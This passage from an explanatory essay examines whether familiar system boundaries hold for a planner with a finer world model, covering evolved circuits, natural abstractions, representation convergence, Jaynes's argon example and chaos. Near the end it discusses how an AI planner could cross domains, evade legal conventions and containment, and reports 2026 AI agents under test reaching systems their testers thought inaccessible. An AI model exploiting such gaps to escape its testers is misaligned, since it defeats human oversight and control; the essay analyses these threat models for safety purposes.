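Other circuits depended on their surroundings in less obvious ways. One group worked only while an oscilloscope, a device for measuring voltages, was connected, because current flowed through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, an oscillator's frequency changed by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance he expected in the circuit did not oscillate.

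These dependencies make the circuits hard to use elsewhere. Engineers impose a boundary when they treat every output as a 0 or a 1. This wastes some of what the transistors can do, but it lets a factory replace one transistor with another and lets a customer use the product in cold weather. A planner that ignored such boundaries would have to find its interactions again for each chip, as Thompson's search did, or use only interactions that all the chips share. Bird and Layzell compared the circuits to organisms adapted to a very stable environment, which also tend to be efficient specialists.

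Finding an interaction again does not always take much work. Thompson's circuit took 5,000 generations to evolve but only 100 more to adapt to its new location. Users of the HP-41 calculator did not have to find their tricks again, because the tricks worked on every machine of that model. How widely an interaction can be used depends on whether it comes from the design, which all copies share, or from the accidents of one copy.

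### Designs by machine learning

Engineers now use machine learning to design antennas, filters and other parts that handle radio waves and light, and in 2024 Karahan and colleagues applied it to wireless chips. Such parts are hard to design because electromagnetic fields extend past the edge of each component. For example, metasurfaces are thin sheets covered with tiny structures that steer light or radio waves. Traditional methods design each structure separately and neglect its coupling to its neighbours.

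According to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Metasurfaces Spanning Multidimensional Light Field Control and Free Space Computing* (2026), An and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how a structure in a metasurface behaves from its own shape and the shapes of its neighbours. The network could then correct for the coupling between neighbours within milliseconds, and the corrected metasurfaces sent significantly more of the light in the intended direction.

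Designers had left this coupling out because simulating a large surface for every possible arrangement takes too long. The equations of electromagnetism contain it, and a full simulation would have revealed it. Their boundary therefore came from the amount of computation required. When less computation was needed, they included the coupling, as the formula for simplified plans implies.

Most work of this kind aims at speed, not at finding unsuspected interactions. The systematic review *Surrogate-Based EM Design of RF and Microwave Components* (2026) covers models that stand in for slow simulations. It found that engineers have used them mainly for antennas and filters, and mostly to help optimise a design.

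*Cross‐scale Material‐Structure Synergy for 2D Metamaterials*, another review, reports that engineers generally train these networks on large numbers of simulations. A network trained this way cannot learn a coupling that the simulations leave out, such as the one with the soldering iron.

Bird and Layzell made this argument about simulation in general. Whoever writes a simulation has to specify how the surroundings can affect the system, and can in practice include only what seems relevant. They concluded that evolving new kinds of sensor in a simulation is practically impossible. But their conclusion is too strong for simulations that start from basic physics. The equations determine how all the structures on a metasurface interact, so nobody has to list each pair of neighbours. Such a simulation still omits influences from outside the region it covers and from unmeasured flaws in the material.

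This difference also affects whether a design for one device works on another. All copies of a metasurface obey the same equations, so a design based on those equations should work on each copy as long as manufacturing errors are small. A search on a physical chip can discover interactions that no one has modelled, but finding out which of them are peculiar to that chip requires testing the design on other chips.

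Computing power would therefore help a planner most with couplings that people already know in principle, such as those on a metasurface. Thompson's program had no model of electronics and found the link to the unconnected cells by measuring what the real chip did.

### Boundaries that held

The evolved circuits became famous partly because they were surprising. A search that found nothing outside the designers' rules would have made a less interesting paper. If researchers mostly publish the surprises, the published cases will make boundaries look weaker than they are.

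Suppose researchers closely examine 100 boundaries and ten fail. If they publish 90% of the failures but only 10% of the boundaries that held, nine of each will appear in print. A reader would conclude that half of all boundaries fail, when the true share is one in ten.

Automated searches sometimes end up inside the usual boundaries. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reported that several evolutionary programs had produced designs that other inventors had already patented. The programs could have searched elsewhere but reached the same designs as human engineers, which suggests that the engineers' restrictions did little harm in those cases. The article also described evolved designs that engineers could not explain, but it gave no frequency for either outcome.

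The brain recordings and the height study are less vulnerable to this bias, because the researchers decided in advance to cover everything they could reach and reported negative as well as positive results. The brain researchers found 38 areas from which they could not reliably work out the wheel's speed, and the height study found that 79% of the genome contributed almost nothing to height through common variants. Such surveys can measure how far an effect spreads, whereas a single evolved circuit can only show that a hidden interaction exists.

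But even these surveys give little indication of how often a planner could benefit from a finer model. They counted detectable effects, and an effect that takes 5 million people to detect is rarely a practical way to change anything. The circuits are evidence that such effects can be used, but each came from a search designed to look for unusual solutions, on hardware that a computer could rewire thousands of times. Few systems that people care about, such as economies or living bodies, allow that many trials.

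A fairer estimate would start from a list of boundaries that people rely on, drawn up before anyone knew which would fail. Researchers would put the same effort into testing each one and count a boundary as broken only if someone reached a goal with fewer resources by crossing it. They would then check whether the same method worked on a second copy of the system.

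## Whether different learners arrive at the same divisions

Another way to test a boundary is to compare where different observers draw it. If observers with very different senses all draw it in the same place, it probably belongs to the world, as Wimsatt's example of the speck of dust under the microscope suggested. People, animals and computer programs can serve as such observers because they differ in their senses, their memories and how much they can compute.

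Agreement among learners about where to divide a system is evidence that the divisions belong to the world only if the learners have different limits. Theorists of group selection, for example, agreed with one another because they all needed the same simplification.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), has argued that most learners do converge. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that short summaries capture most of what matters about large systems, and that a wide range of minds learn to use the same summaries. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Jenner, Lang and Chan split this into several claims that could be true or false independently. The first is that most learners choose from one small stock of summaries. The second is that the items in the stock are distinct, so it includes a gear's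 speed of rotation and its temperature but not arbitrary mixtures of the two. The third is that any general learner can learn any item, as someone who has never seen snow needs only a few examples to learn what it is. The fourth is that both people and machine-learning models use summaries from this stock.

The main argument that different learners arrive at the same divisions is that distant things affect each other in few predictable ways. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, as would almost any other creature nearby. It has no use for the movements of each hair, because noise drowns out their effects before they reach the mouse. This resembles Simon's proposition that parts affect one another only in aggregate, with noise as the reason the details drop out.

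The hypothesis does not imply that a more capable learner would stop at the same level of detail as people. Jenner and colleagues noted that larger minds may track some things in more detail than people can handle.

### Two conditions for a shared variable

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain observations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when two agents who explain the same observations with different latent variables can translate between them. They call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions:

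- *Mediation:* the variable accounts for all the dependence between the parts, so for anyone who knows its value, one part gives no further information about another.
- *Redundancy:* each part alone is enough to work out the variable's value.

Suppose a thermostat holds a room at either 18 or 22 degrees, and nobody can see the dial. Someone takes two batches of 25 thermometer readings, each with a random error of about 2 degrees. Alice explains the readings by the thermostat's setting. Once we know the setting, only independent errors remain, so one batch does not help us predict the other. We can also infer the setting almost perfectly from either batch. A single reading would be closer to the wrong setting about one time in six, but the average of 25 readings has an error of only about 0.4 degrees and would be closer to the wrong setting less than once in three million times.

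Bob explains the same readings with another variable, such as the boiler's fuel use. If his variable also accounts for all the dependence between the batches, then by the theorem anyone who knows its value can work out the setting, which is Alice's variable. Suppose Bob's variable left the setting uncertain. The first batch would then reveal the setting and improve our prediction of the second batch, which contradicts the assumption that Bob's variable accounts for all the dependence between them.

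Alice's variable is guaranteed to translate into Bob's terms only if it is a natural latent variable. Bob can use the first batch as his variable, because someone who already knows that batch learns nothing new from it. In that case, Alice's variable translates only if the first batch reveals it. Bob could equally use the second batch, so that batch must reveal it too.

The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then 1,000 times more, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

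A temperature that can take any value is a harder case. Suppose the thermostat can hold any temperature from 15 to 25 degrees, and the average of each batch has an error of 0.05 degrees. The exact temperature accounts for all the dependence between the batches, but neither batch is precise enough to determine its third decimal place. The temperature to the nearest degree is easy to recover, since one batch leaves only 0.13 bits of uncertainty about it on average. But both batches also carry information about the tenths of a degree, so they share about 1.9 bits that the rounded temperature does not explain. Rounding to the nearest 0.2 degrees leaves about 0.65 bits of uncertainty and about 0.3 bits of unexplained shared information, and no choice of rounding makes both small.

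If Bob's variable accounts for all the dependence, it leaves at most 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the temperature to the nearest degree. There is no similar guarantee for the thousandths of a degree, so the theorem gives more reason to expect agreement on coarse descriptions than on fine ones.

### How this relates to weak coupling

Wentworth and Lorell also considered systems in which one component hardly changes over some period while the rest is thoroughly scrambled. They expect the lasting component to be an approximately natural variable between the states at the start and end. A nearly decomposable system fits this description because it remains in its current part while its state within that part settles.

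The systems with two blocks of two states show how the conditions relate to weak coupling and closure. The table takes the present state and the next state as the two things to explain, and the present block as the latent variable:

| Chance of crossing from the two states of a block | Uncertainty about the present block for someone who knows the next state (bits) | Dependence that the block does not explain (bits) |
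|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.081 | 0 |
| 0 and 0.02 | 0.081 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0 and 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.61 |

The last column measures how far closure fails, and the middle column is small only if the coupling is weak. A block that is closed but leaks heavily does not qualify, because the next state gives almost no information about where the system was. Weak coupling ensures both conditions here, since it also limits how far closure can fail. This is the best mathematical reason to expect different learners to find the same parts in a nearly decomposable system.

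### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the two agents to make the same predictions about the observations they are explaining. A person and a planner with finer instruments would usually make different ones. In the system with the uneven leak of 0 and 0.02, a planner that detects state 1 can predict that the system will stay in its block, while a person who sees only the block expects the system to leave one time in a hundred.

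Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires agreement only on some observations, so it may still cover part of what the two agents know. Before either has looked at the system, for example, both would give the same odds for any long record of blocks. A natural variable in that record would have a translation in the planner's model. But the planner could still divide the system differently from the person, because it can keep the system in its block by resetting the state, which requires the distinction that the person leaves out.

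The agents must also agree on how to split the observations into parts, so the theorem assumes one shared partition in order to explain agreement on others. Jenner and colleagues had raised the same difficulty about Wentworth's earlier definitions. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero, so either one's position reveals which side the other is on. If a physicist instead describes the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, the shared information disappears.

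Wentworth replied that causes act locally, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world, and that nobody has reason to use variables that mix several distant places. His critics doubted this, since a centre of mass mixes distant places and physicists use it routinely. His reply works best for agents that sense and act in one place at a time, like the heater that warms a single cubicle.

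Another objection was that the theory covers how much information a variable contains but not how hard that information is to extract. Some mathematical functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's variable were Alice's scrambled by such a function, it would determine hers exactly, but nobody could carry out the translation in practice. Wentworth accepted this objection, and the 2025 theorem does not address it. The theorem does apply to two finite sets of observations and tolerates error, which answers the complaint that earlier results held only at infinite distances, where even a gear's rotation no longer matters.

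No one has yet proved that evolution or training produces learners that use natural variables. Wentworth and Lorell gave two informal reasons to expect it. A natural variable is the smallest one that accounts for the dependence between the parts, so it suits a learner that can pass on only a little information. It is also the largest one that can be recovered from any single part, so it suits a learner that cannot rely on any particular input. Both reasons depend on the learner's limits, so a planner with plenty of bandwidth and reliable sensors would have less need for such variables, even if it could easily compute them.

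### What trained networks have in common

The best-known evidence that learners converge comes from artificial neural networks. A network represents each input, such as a photograph, as a long list of numbers, and similar inputs get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different goals are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato, who compared what people perceive to shadows of a truer world.

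Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on many tasks resembled one another, while weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to the language model. The score is the average share of these that matched. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 for two unrelated models. They left open whether 0.16 is strong or weak agreement.

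Their mathematical argument covers an idealised world of separate events. It concerns learners that judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. Such a learner ends up measuring the similarity of events *a* and *b* by

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))],

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together. If each event occurs in 1% of periods and both occur in 0.5%, they coincide 50 times as often as chance would produce, and the learner treats them as very similar. These probabilities belong to the events, so a learner that sees pictures and one that reads text will arrive at the same similarities, provided that each event has exactly one picture and one description.

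A person and a planner with finer sensors would not meet that condition, because one reading on the person's instrument would correspond to many on the planner's. Huh and colleagues recognised this problem for observations that lose information, and suggested that the information shared by the two kinds of input limits how closely the poorer representation can match the richer one.

### Later tests of the claim

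Part of the reported convergence came from the measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. Representations with more dimensions score higher by chance on some measures. Networks with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the pictures and captions, recomputed the scores, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

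They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the data, but stayed at about 0.85 on one based on nearest neighbours. Networks increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but the team found no such agreement on how far apart they are.

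Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then tested how fine-grained the agreement about neighbours is. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may just be the other vehicles. With millions, a vision model can find cars in the same pose and a language model can find captions about the same make of car, so the two lists no longer match. When the collection grew to 15 million, the score for agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, continued to agree as the collections grew. Vision and language models also continued to agree if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, but this tests only whether they agree about broad categories.

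Koepke and colleagues also reported that the link with ability weakens for recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the weakening depends on the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a broad multiple-choice exam and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for long, careful descriptions of photographs. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so caption length does not explain the result. Agreement did not rise significantly with scores on a test of mathematical reasoning.

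| Comparison | Average share of ten nearest neighbours in common |
|---|---|
| Unrelated models, 1,024 items | 0.01 |
| Vision and language, Wikipedia, 1,024 items (Koepke and colleagues) | 0.135 |
| Vision and language, 15 million items (Koepke and colleagues) | 0.008 |
| Vision and language, careful captions, 1,024 items (Herbst and colleagues) | Above 0.3 |
| Two models of the same kind, 1,024 items (Herbst and colleagues) | About 0.5 |

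Good captions therefore restore the trend in small collections, but Koepke and colleagues found that neither richer captions nor stronger language models produced fine-grained agreement. The networks agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently, much as Bob's variable had to contain the nearest degree but not thousandths of a degree.

Even the coarse agreement is only indirect evidence about near-decomposability, because it concerns which things are of the same kind, whereas Simon asked which parts of a system interact strongly. Two models could agree that a photograph shows a kitchen without agreeing on how to divide the kitchen into parts.

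### Learners that copy people

These networks may agree because they learned from text that people wrote and photographs that people took, rather than because of the structure of the world. Someone who photographs a dog usually puts the whole dog in the picture, and someone who writes the caption uses a word that people already have for it. Networks would then find the same broad categories in pictures and in text whether those categories came from nature or from human habits, so we can't tell from their agreement which explanation is right.

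Huh and colleagues found that arranging colours by how often they appear together in photographs, or colour words by how often they appear together in text, gives roughly the same arrangement as human perception. They took this as a sign of convergence. But ordinary cameras record red, green and blue light to suit human eyes, and people with those eyes wrote the text. Huh and colleagues also acknowledged that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, which may bias those systems towards human-like representations.

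One would expect agreement to weaken where everyday human categories play a smaller role, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match networks for different kinds of data without showing them any matching pairs. The method succeeded on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with short captions, but failed on four other data sets, including environmental sounds, chest X-rays and CT scans. However, the team favoured another explanation for the medical images. The information shared by a scan and its report accounts for only a small fraction of the variation in the data, so it is hard to find without matching pairs.

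Animals are a better test because they did not learn from human text. According to Jenner and colleagues, fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have nerve cells that respond to edges or lines at a particular angle. Edges often mark where one object ends and another begins, so this is evidence that very different brains find some of the same boundaries useful, although common ancestry may explain part of it. These cells form a pinwheel pattern in the visual cortex of some species but not others.

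Networks that learn purely mathematical tasks also have no human categories to copy, but here the evidence is against different learners arriving at the same divisions. Jenner and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which networks trained to combine the elements of mathematical groups learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the data in the same order.

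### Chess concepts that people had missed

The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Jenner and colleagues mention that it developed some concepts that human players use. AlphaZero had no human games to imitate, so this is better evidence of convergence than anything from networks trained on human text.

AlphaZero also appears to have found chess concepts that people had missed. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting new concepts from AlphaZero and presented them to four top grandmasters through positions that illustrate them. All four got better at solving such positions. The researchers concluded that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that humans don't yet have but can learn.

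The result fits the claim that general learners can pick up one another's concepts. It also shows that people had not found all the useful concepts after centuries of successful play, which weakens the argument that divisions must be right because they have worked for so long. But the study could test only concepts that researchers were able to extract and illustrate. If AlphaZero uses others that people cannot grasp, this method would probably not have revealed them. Four players are also too few to tell how easily most people could learn the concepts.

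It is also unusually easy for different learners to agree about chess, because the rules define the board, the pieces and the moves. AlphaZero did not have to work out these parts, and its concepts are patterns among them.

### Variables from video

Learning from video removes this advantage, because the program receives only pixels and has to find the quantities that matter. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, using recordings of physical systems from elastic double pendulums to flames. State variables are the quantities that describe a system's condition completely and without redundancy, such as a pendulum's angle and speed. Without any knowledge of physics, the program estimated how many variables each system needs and proposed candidate sets.

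The system determines how many variables are needed, but there is some choice about which to use. A frictionless pendulum needs two, which can be its angle and speed or its energy and stage in the swing. Either pair determines the other while the pendulum is moving. In the first description, each variable constantly affects the other. In the second, the energy stays constant and affects how quickly the pendulum moves through its swing, but the stage doesn't affect the energy. The couplings therefore depend on the description, as in the two-room building.

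Later programs added requirements to narrow the choice of variables. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes a method that favours variables that change smoothly. In *LyTimeT*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) used correlations to select the "most physically meaningful" variables. These requirements are reasonable, but researchers chose them, which is consistent with Locatello's theorem that observations alone do not determine the hidden factors. A learner that chose variables for their usefulness might prefer different ones for different tasks. Angle and speed are useful for catching a pendulum at a particular point, while energy and stage of the swing are better for timing the small pushes that keep a clock running.

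## Whether familiar domains would dissolve for a planner with a finer model

A learner that uses different variables may also see different things to do. Some writers on AI safety expect that a planner with a far more detailed world model than ours would find actions that cross from one domain into another, a domain being any area that people usually plan for separately, such as chess, medicine or banking. In the terms of near-decomposability, the argument runs as follows:

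1. People treat two domains as separate because the effects of one on the other fall below their tolerance.
2. A planner with a finer model has a lower tolerance, so it detects some of these effects.
3. It can use some of the effects it detects at a cost it accepts.
4. A domain that confines the plans people make therefore need not confine the planner's.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but it is weaker than it may sound. A single usable effect is enough for a plan to reach outside a domain. For the domain to dissolve, usable effects would have to be so common that the division no longer helped the planner at all. For example, someone who discovers that her key also opens her neighbour's door can still treat the two houses as separate when she decides how to heat her own.

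### Boundaries that people keep for other reasons

People separate some domains because the effects between them are too small to notice. Chip designers, for example, ignore the faint influence between circuits that aren't wired together. But many familiar boundaries arose for other reasons.

Professions are separate largely because training takes years. Suppose several people in an office fall ill because the ventilation spreads an infection. Their doctor understands infections and the building's engineer understands air flow. The effect is large, but each of them may miss it because it lies partly outside their training. A planner with both kinds of knowledge could find it because its model would be broader than theirs, even if it measured nothing more precisely.

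Jurisdictions are separate because people obey and enforce laws. The coupling between them is substantial and well known, since goods, money and polluted rivers cross borders. A planner could get around such a boundary by finding a gap in the rules, persuading an official or breaking the law, but a finer model of physics would not help with any of these.

Markets can be separate because trade between them costs too much. If a crate of apples costs 10 in one town and 13 in the next, and carrying it costs 4, nobody trades. A planner that can carry a crate for 1 earns 2 on the first crate. But its purchases raise the price in the cheaper town and its sales lower the price in the other, and the profit disappears once the gap has shrunk to 1.

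A physical boundary doesn't react when something crosses it. A wall lets through as much heat on the hundredth day as on the first if the temperatures are the same, whereas a legislature may close a loophole as soon as someone uses it. A planner that relies on a gap in a convention may therefore be able to use it only once. But conventions often depend on penalties designed for people, and the threat of prison that keeps an accountant within the law may not deter a program.

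In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems that their testers had thought were inaccessible. Where someone had misconfigured the test, this is weak evidence for the argument, because the agents used an ordinary connection that a person could have found by checking the settings. Such a case shows that people can be wrong about whether a boundary is closed, but not that a finer model finds openings that careful people would miss.

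### Two kinds of argon

In *The Gibbs Paradox*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1992) worked out an example in which an invisible difference becomes useful. He discussed a puzzle about entropy that J. Willard Gibbs had described in the 1870s. Entropy rises when two different gases at the same temperature and pressure mix, but not when two portions of the same gas mix. Here, the rise in entropy measures the work that someone could have obtained from the mixing but did not.

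Jaynes imagined two kinds of argon, A1 and A2, that are identical except that A2 dissolves in Whifnium, an imaginary element that nobody has discovered yet. A box has A1 on one side of a partition and A2 on the other. If someone removes the partition, the gases mix, but the temperature and pressure stay the same. Physicists who don't know about Whifnium will report that nothing has changed, and their theory will correctly predict every measurement they can make.

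Once Whifnium is available, someone can put a piston made of it next to the partition. A2 passes through the piston and soon presses equally on both sides. A1 cannot pass, so it can do work by pushing the piston as it expands. The energy comes from heat in the surroundings. Jaynes added a second imaginary element, Whafnium, which lets A1 through but not A2. A Whafnium piston can extract work from the expansion of A2.

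The total work is the temperature *T* multiplied by the rise in entropy, or

*W* = −*nRT* [*f* ln *f* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *f*)],

where *n* is the number of moles of gas, *R* is the gas constant and *f* is the share that is A1. For one mole in equal parts at 300 kelvin (27 °C), the results are:

| What the experimenter has | Work obtained (joules) |
|---|---|
| No idea that there are two kinds of argon, and no pistons | 0 |
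| Proof that there are two kinds, but no pistons | 0 |
| A Whifnium piston | 864 |
| A Whifnium piston and a Whafnium piston | 1,729 |

The last figure is enough to lift a person who weighs 70 kilograms about two and a half metres.

In Jaynes's story, the discovery of Whifnium supplies both the knowledge and the means. The second row of the table shows that knowledge without the means yields nothing. Someone who owned a Whifnium piston without knowing what it does could not deliberately get anything from it either, though she might put it in the box by chance and see it move. Thompson's evolved circuit came about through this kind of trial and error. A planner that can easily try things on the real system may therefore need less knowledge in advance.

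The experimenter also needs gases that start out separate. If the two kinds of argon have already mixed, the pistons yield no work, and separating the gases takes at least as much work as mixing them would have yielded. Similarly, trade between the two towns yields a gain only while their apple prices differ. In general, an interaction is a source of gain only while there is a difference for it to even out.

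Jaynes used the example to defend the idea that entropy depends on human information. He compared entropy to the number of fish someone catches, which is an objective fact but depends on how much she knows about fish. Two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same gas without either being wrong, because each describes what is possible with a particular set of controls. Even after the discovery of Whifnium, a physicist who chose not to use it could keep treating argon as one gas and still predict all of his own experiments correctly. By the same reasoning, a familiar boundary can be correct for everything people can do and fail for a planner that can do more.

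Someone who has the pistons can also trick someone who has never heard of them. The second person sees a box turn heat from its surroundings entirely into work while the gas inside ends up apparently unchanged, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Jaynes then imagined a third person who knows that A2 itself comes in two kinds and can trick them both, and so on without end. He claimed that a physical system always has more variables than anyone observes or controls. That is plausible, but he did not prove it, and it does not imply that each further variable would be as useful as the last.

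He advised anyone who sees an apparent violation of the second law to look for a variable they have overlooked. People supervising a planner could do the same. If it achieves something their model rules out, it has probably used an interaction their model omits. This works only if they see the result and trust their model enough to be surprised.

Physicists still discuss the example, and McGlynn (2025) endorsed Jaynes's treatment as logically consistent and useful for teaching. The formula assumes pistons that separate the two gases perfectly, and it gives the same amount of work however similar the gases are. The slightest difference would therefore seem to be as useful to a planner as a large one. But in *Explanation of the Gibbs paradox within the framework of quantum thermodynamics*, Allahverdyan and Nieuwenhuizen showed that under quantum mechanics the work obtainable from mixing shrinks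 smoothly to zero as the gases become identical.

Another quantum result favours the planner. Yadin, Morris and Adesso (2020), in *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox*, modelled a gas whose two kinds differ only in spin, a quantum property that one observer can detect and another can't. When two identical particles swap places, their joint state either stays the same, as it does for bosons, or changes sign. So if swapping two bosons leaves their spin state unchanged, it must also leave their arrangement of positions unchanged. The positions therefore carry information about the spins, and an observer who can act only on positions can still extract work from mixing the two kinds. With very many particles and very many available positions, this observer can extract as much work as one who detects the spins directly.

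The model leaves out forces between the particles, and extracting the work requires operations that act on all of them jointly, which is much harder than moving a piston. Even so, the model qualifies Jaynes's account, in which an observer with no access to the difference between the gases can extract no work from it. A planner may be able to exploit a variable that none of its instruments measures, if physical laws tie that variable to one it can control.

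### What a weak effect costs to use

Jaynes's pistons need no extra energy once someone has discovered the right elements, but most ways of using a weak effect do. In the two-room building, warming one room through the wall within an hour took about a hundred times as much heat as warming it directly. If a plan has to work through several such boundaries, the losses multiply. Three links that each pass on a hundredth of an effect together pass on a millionth of it, unless something amplifies it along the way.

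Gravity is an extreme case. In *Rich domain*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, remarks that because of gravity everything interacts with everything. This is true, but a person who weighs 70 kilograms and stands a metre from a pen attracts it with only about half a billionth of the pull of the Earth. If the pen floated freely and nothing else disturbed it, it would drift about three centimetres in an hour. On a desk, friction holds it still. Everything can therefore interact even though nearly all the interactions are useless to a planner.

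Searching for usable effects also takes effort. Suppose that a finer model reveals 1,000 new effects, that testing each one takes 1 unit of effort, and that only one proves useful, saving 200 units. The search would then take more effort than it saved. If the same effect works on ten identical systems, it saves 2,000 units, and the search is worthwhile. A planner would therefore gain most from interactions that many copies of a system share, such as those in the HP-41 calculators, and least from the peculiarities of a single economy or person.

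### Noise, chaos and limited computation

A planner with a finer model can take account of smaller effects, but only those it can detect. If the usual description is closed, further detail does not improve predictions of the quantities it tracks. If an effect lies far below the noise, the planner may need billions of readings to detect it. In a chaotic system, small errors also grow until they make the prediction useless.

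Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about the position of a pinball grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. The same growth rate gives the result for other errors:

| Initial error in the ball's position | Bounces until the error is as large as a disk |
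|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | About 2 |
| 1 micrometre | About 6 |
| 1 nanometre | About 11 |
| Size of an atom (0.1 nanometres) | 12 |

Measuring the ball ten million times more precisely lets the planner predict only ten more bounces. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes more generally that better instruments can reduce some uncertainty about a chaotic system, but quantum effects limit how far, so even an arbitrarily intelligent agent cannot know some important things about the future.

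That limits prediction, but control can sometimes do without long predictions. If a player could see the ball and nudge it after every bounce, a 1-millimetre error would grow only to 5 millimetres before the next correction. Real players can touch the ball only near the bottom of the table, so they avoid the chaotic part. A commenter on *You can’t predict a game of pinball* thought that control usually looks like this, since it is wiser to avoid situations that demand genius. A comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that a capable planner would make plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos would limit such a planner but argues that it could still outsmart humanity.

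These replies are reasonable, but they change what the planner gains from its finer model. If it steers around chaotic systems, it leaves alone many of the interactions the model has revealed. Its advantage then comes from choosing better among fairly predictable options that people can often see too.

In weather forecasting, extra detail can make an imperfect model worse. AI weather models learn from about 40 years of records to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. Pangu-Weather, one of these models, has versions that advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran each version separately. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead, but the 1-hour version only up to 2.0 days.

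Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that coarse training data leave out the small, fast motions in which errors grow most quickly. A model trained on such data still learns how these motions typically affect the large ones, but avoids their fast-growing errors. They tested this in a simulated system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at the finest time step predicted the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals.

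An ideal predictor would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore the surplus. The weather models do worse because they are imperfect. The 1-hour version also has to take 24 steps to cover a day, and the errors it makes at each step may explain part of the drop in performance. Any real planner will have limited data and an imperfect model too, and these limits give it a reason to plan with coarse variables.

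Coarse models underestimate how quickly a tiny disturbance grows, an error that the physics-based models do not share. A planner that relied on a coarse model could therefore misjudge the effects of its own small interventions. It might need the coarse model to predict what will happen if it does nothing, and a finer one to predict what a slight push would do.

Weather may also be predictable in detail beyond the two weeks or so that meteorologists have long taken as the limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions for 732 forecasts from 2020 and reduced the average error ten days ahead by 86%. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, some skill lasted for 33 days. But they found these starting conditions by working backwards from weather that had already happened. When they put the same conditions into Pangu-Weather,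 the errors fell by at most 21%, which suggests that many of the adjustments had compensated for faults in the first model. It is not known whether anyone could find such conditions in time to use them. A planner faces the same difficulty when it knows that some precise state would lead to the outcome it wants but can't tell in advance which one.

Each extra detail multiplies the combinations a planner has to consider, so even a very fast planner will have to divide the world into parts. Those parts need not match ours. For example, the planner might track one effect that crosses between two of our domains and neglect a hundred effects inside them.

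### What writers on AI safety expect

*Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to our intelligence, if we cannot search through all the best strategies and the known rules do not let us firmly exclude some event. The page ranks domains by richness, from purely logical tic-tac-toe, through logical chess and go, to tic-tac-toe in the real world, then the human brain, the internet and the world as a whole. Real tic-tac-toe ranks above logical go because a player with a body can do much more than mark squares. The page recommends assuming that a smarter intelligence could exploit the tiniest loophole. This is sensible caution for someone who designs safeguards, but it is not an estimate of how many loopholes exist, because failing to prove that nothing can cross a boundary is different from having evidence that something can.

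Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) described agents whose possible strategies people cannot all hold in mind. A strong chess program is like this for a novice within the game, but the novice can be sure that it won't overturn the board. Yudkowsky noted that an agent could also be hard to predict because it searches a part of a domain that people handle badly, even if it is less competent than a person overall. Thompson's search fits this description well, since it produced a circuit he could not fully explain.

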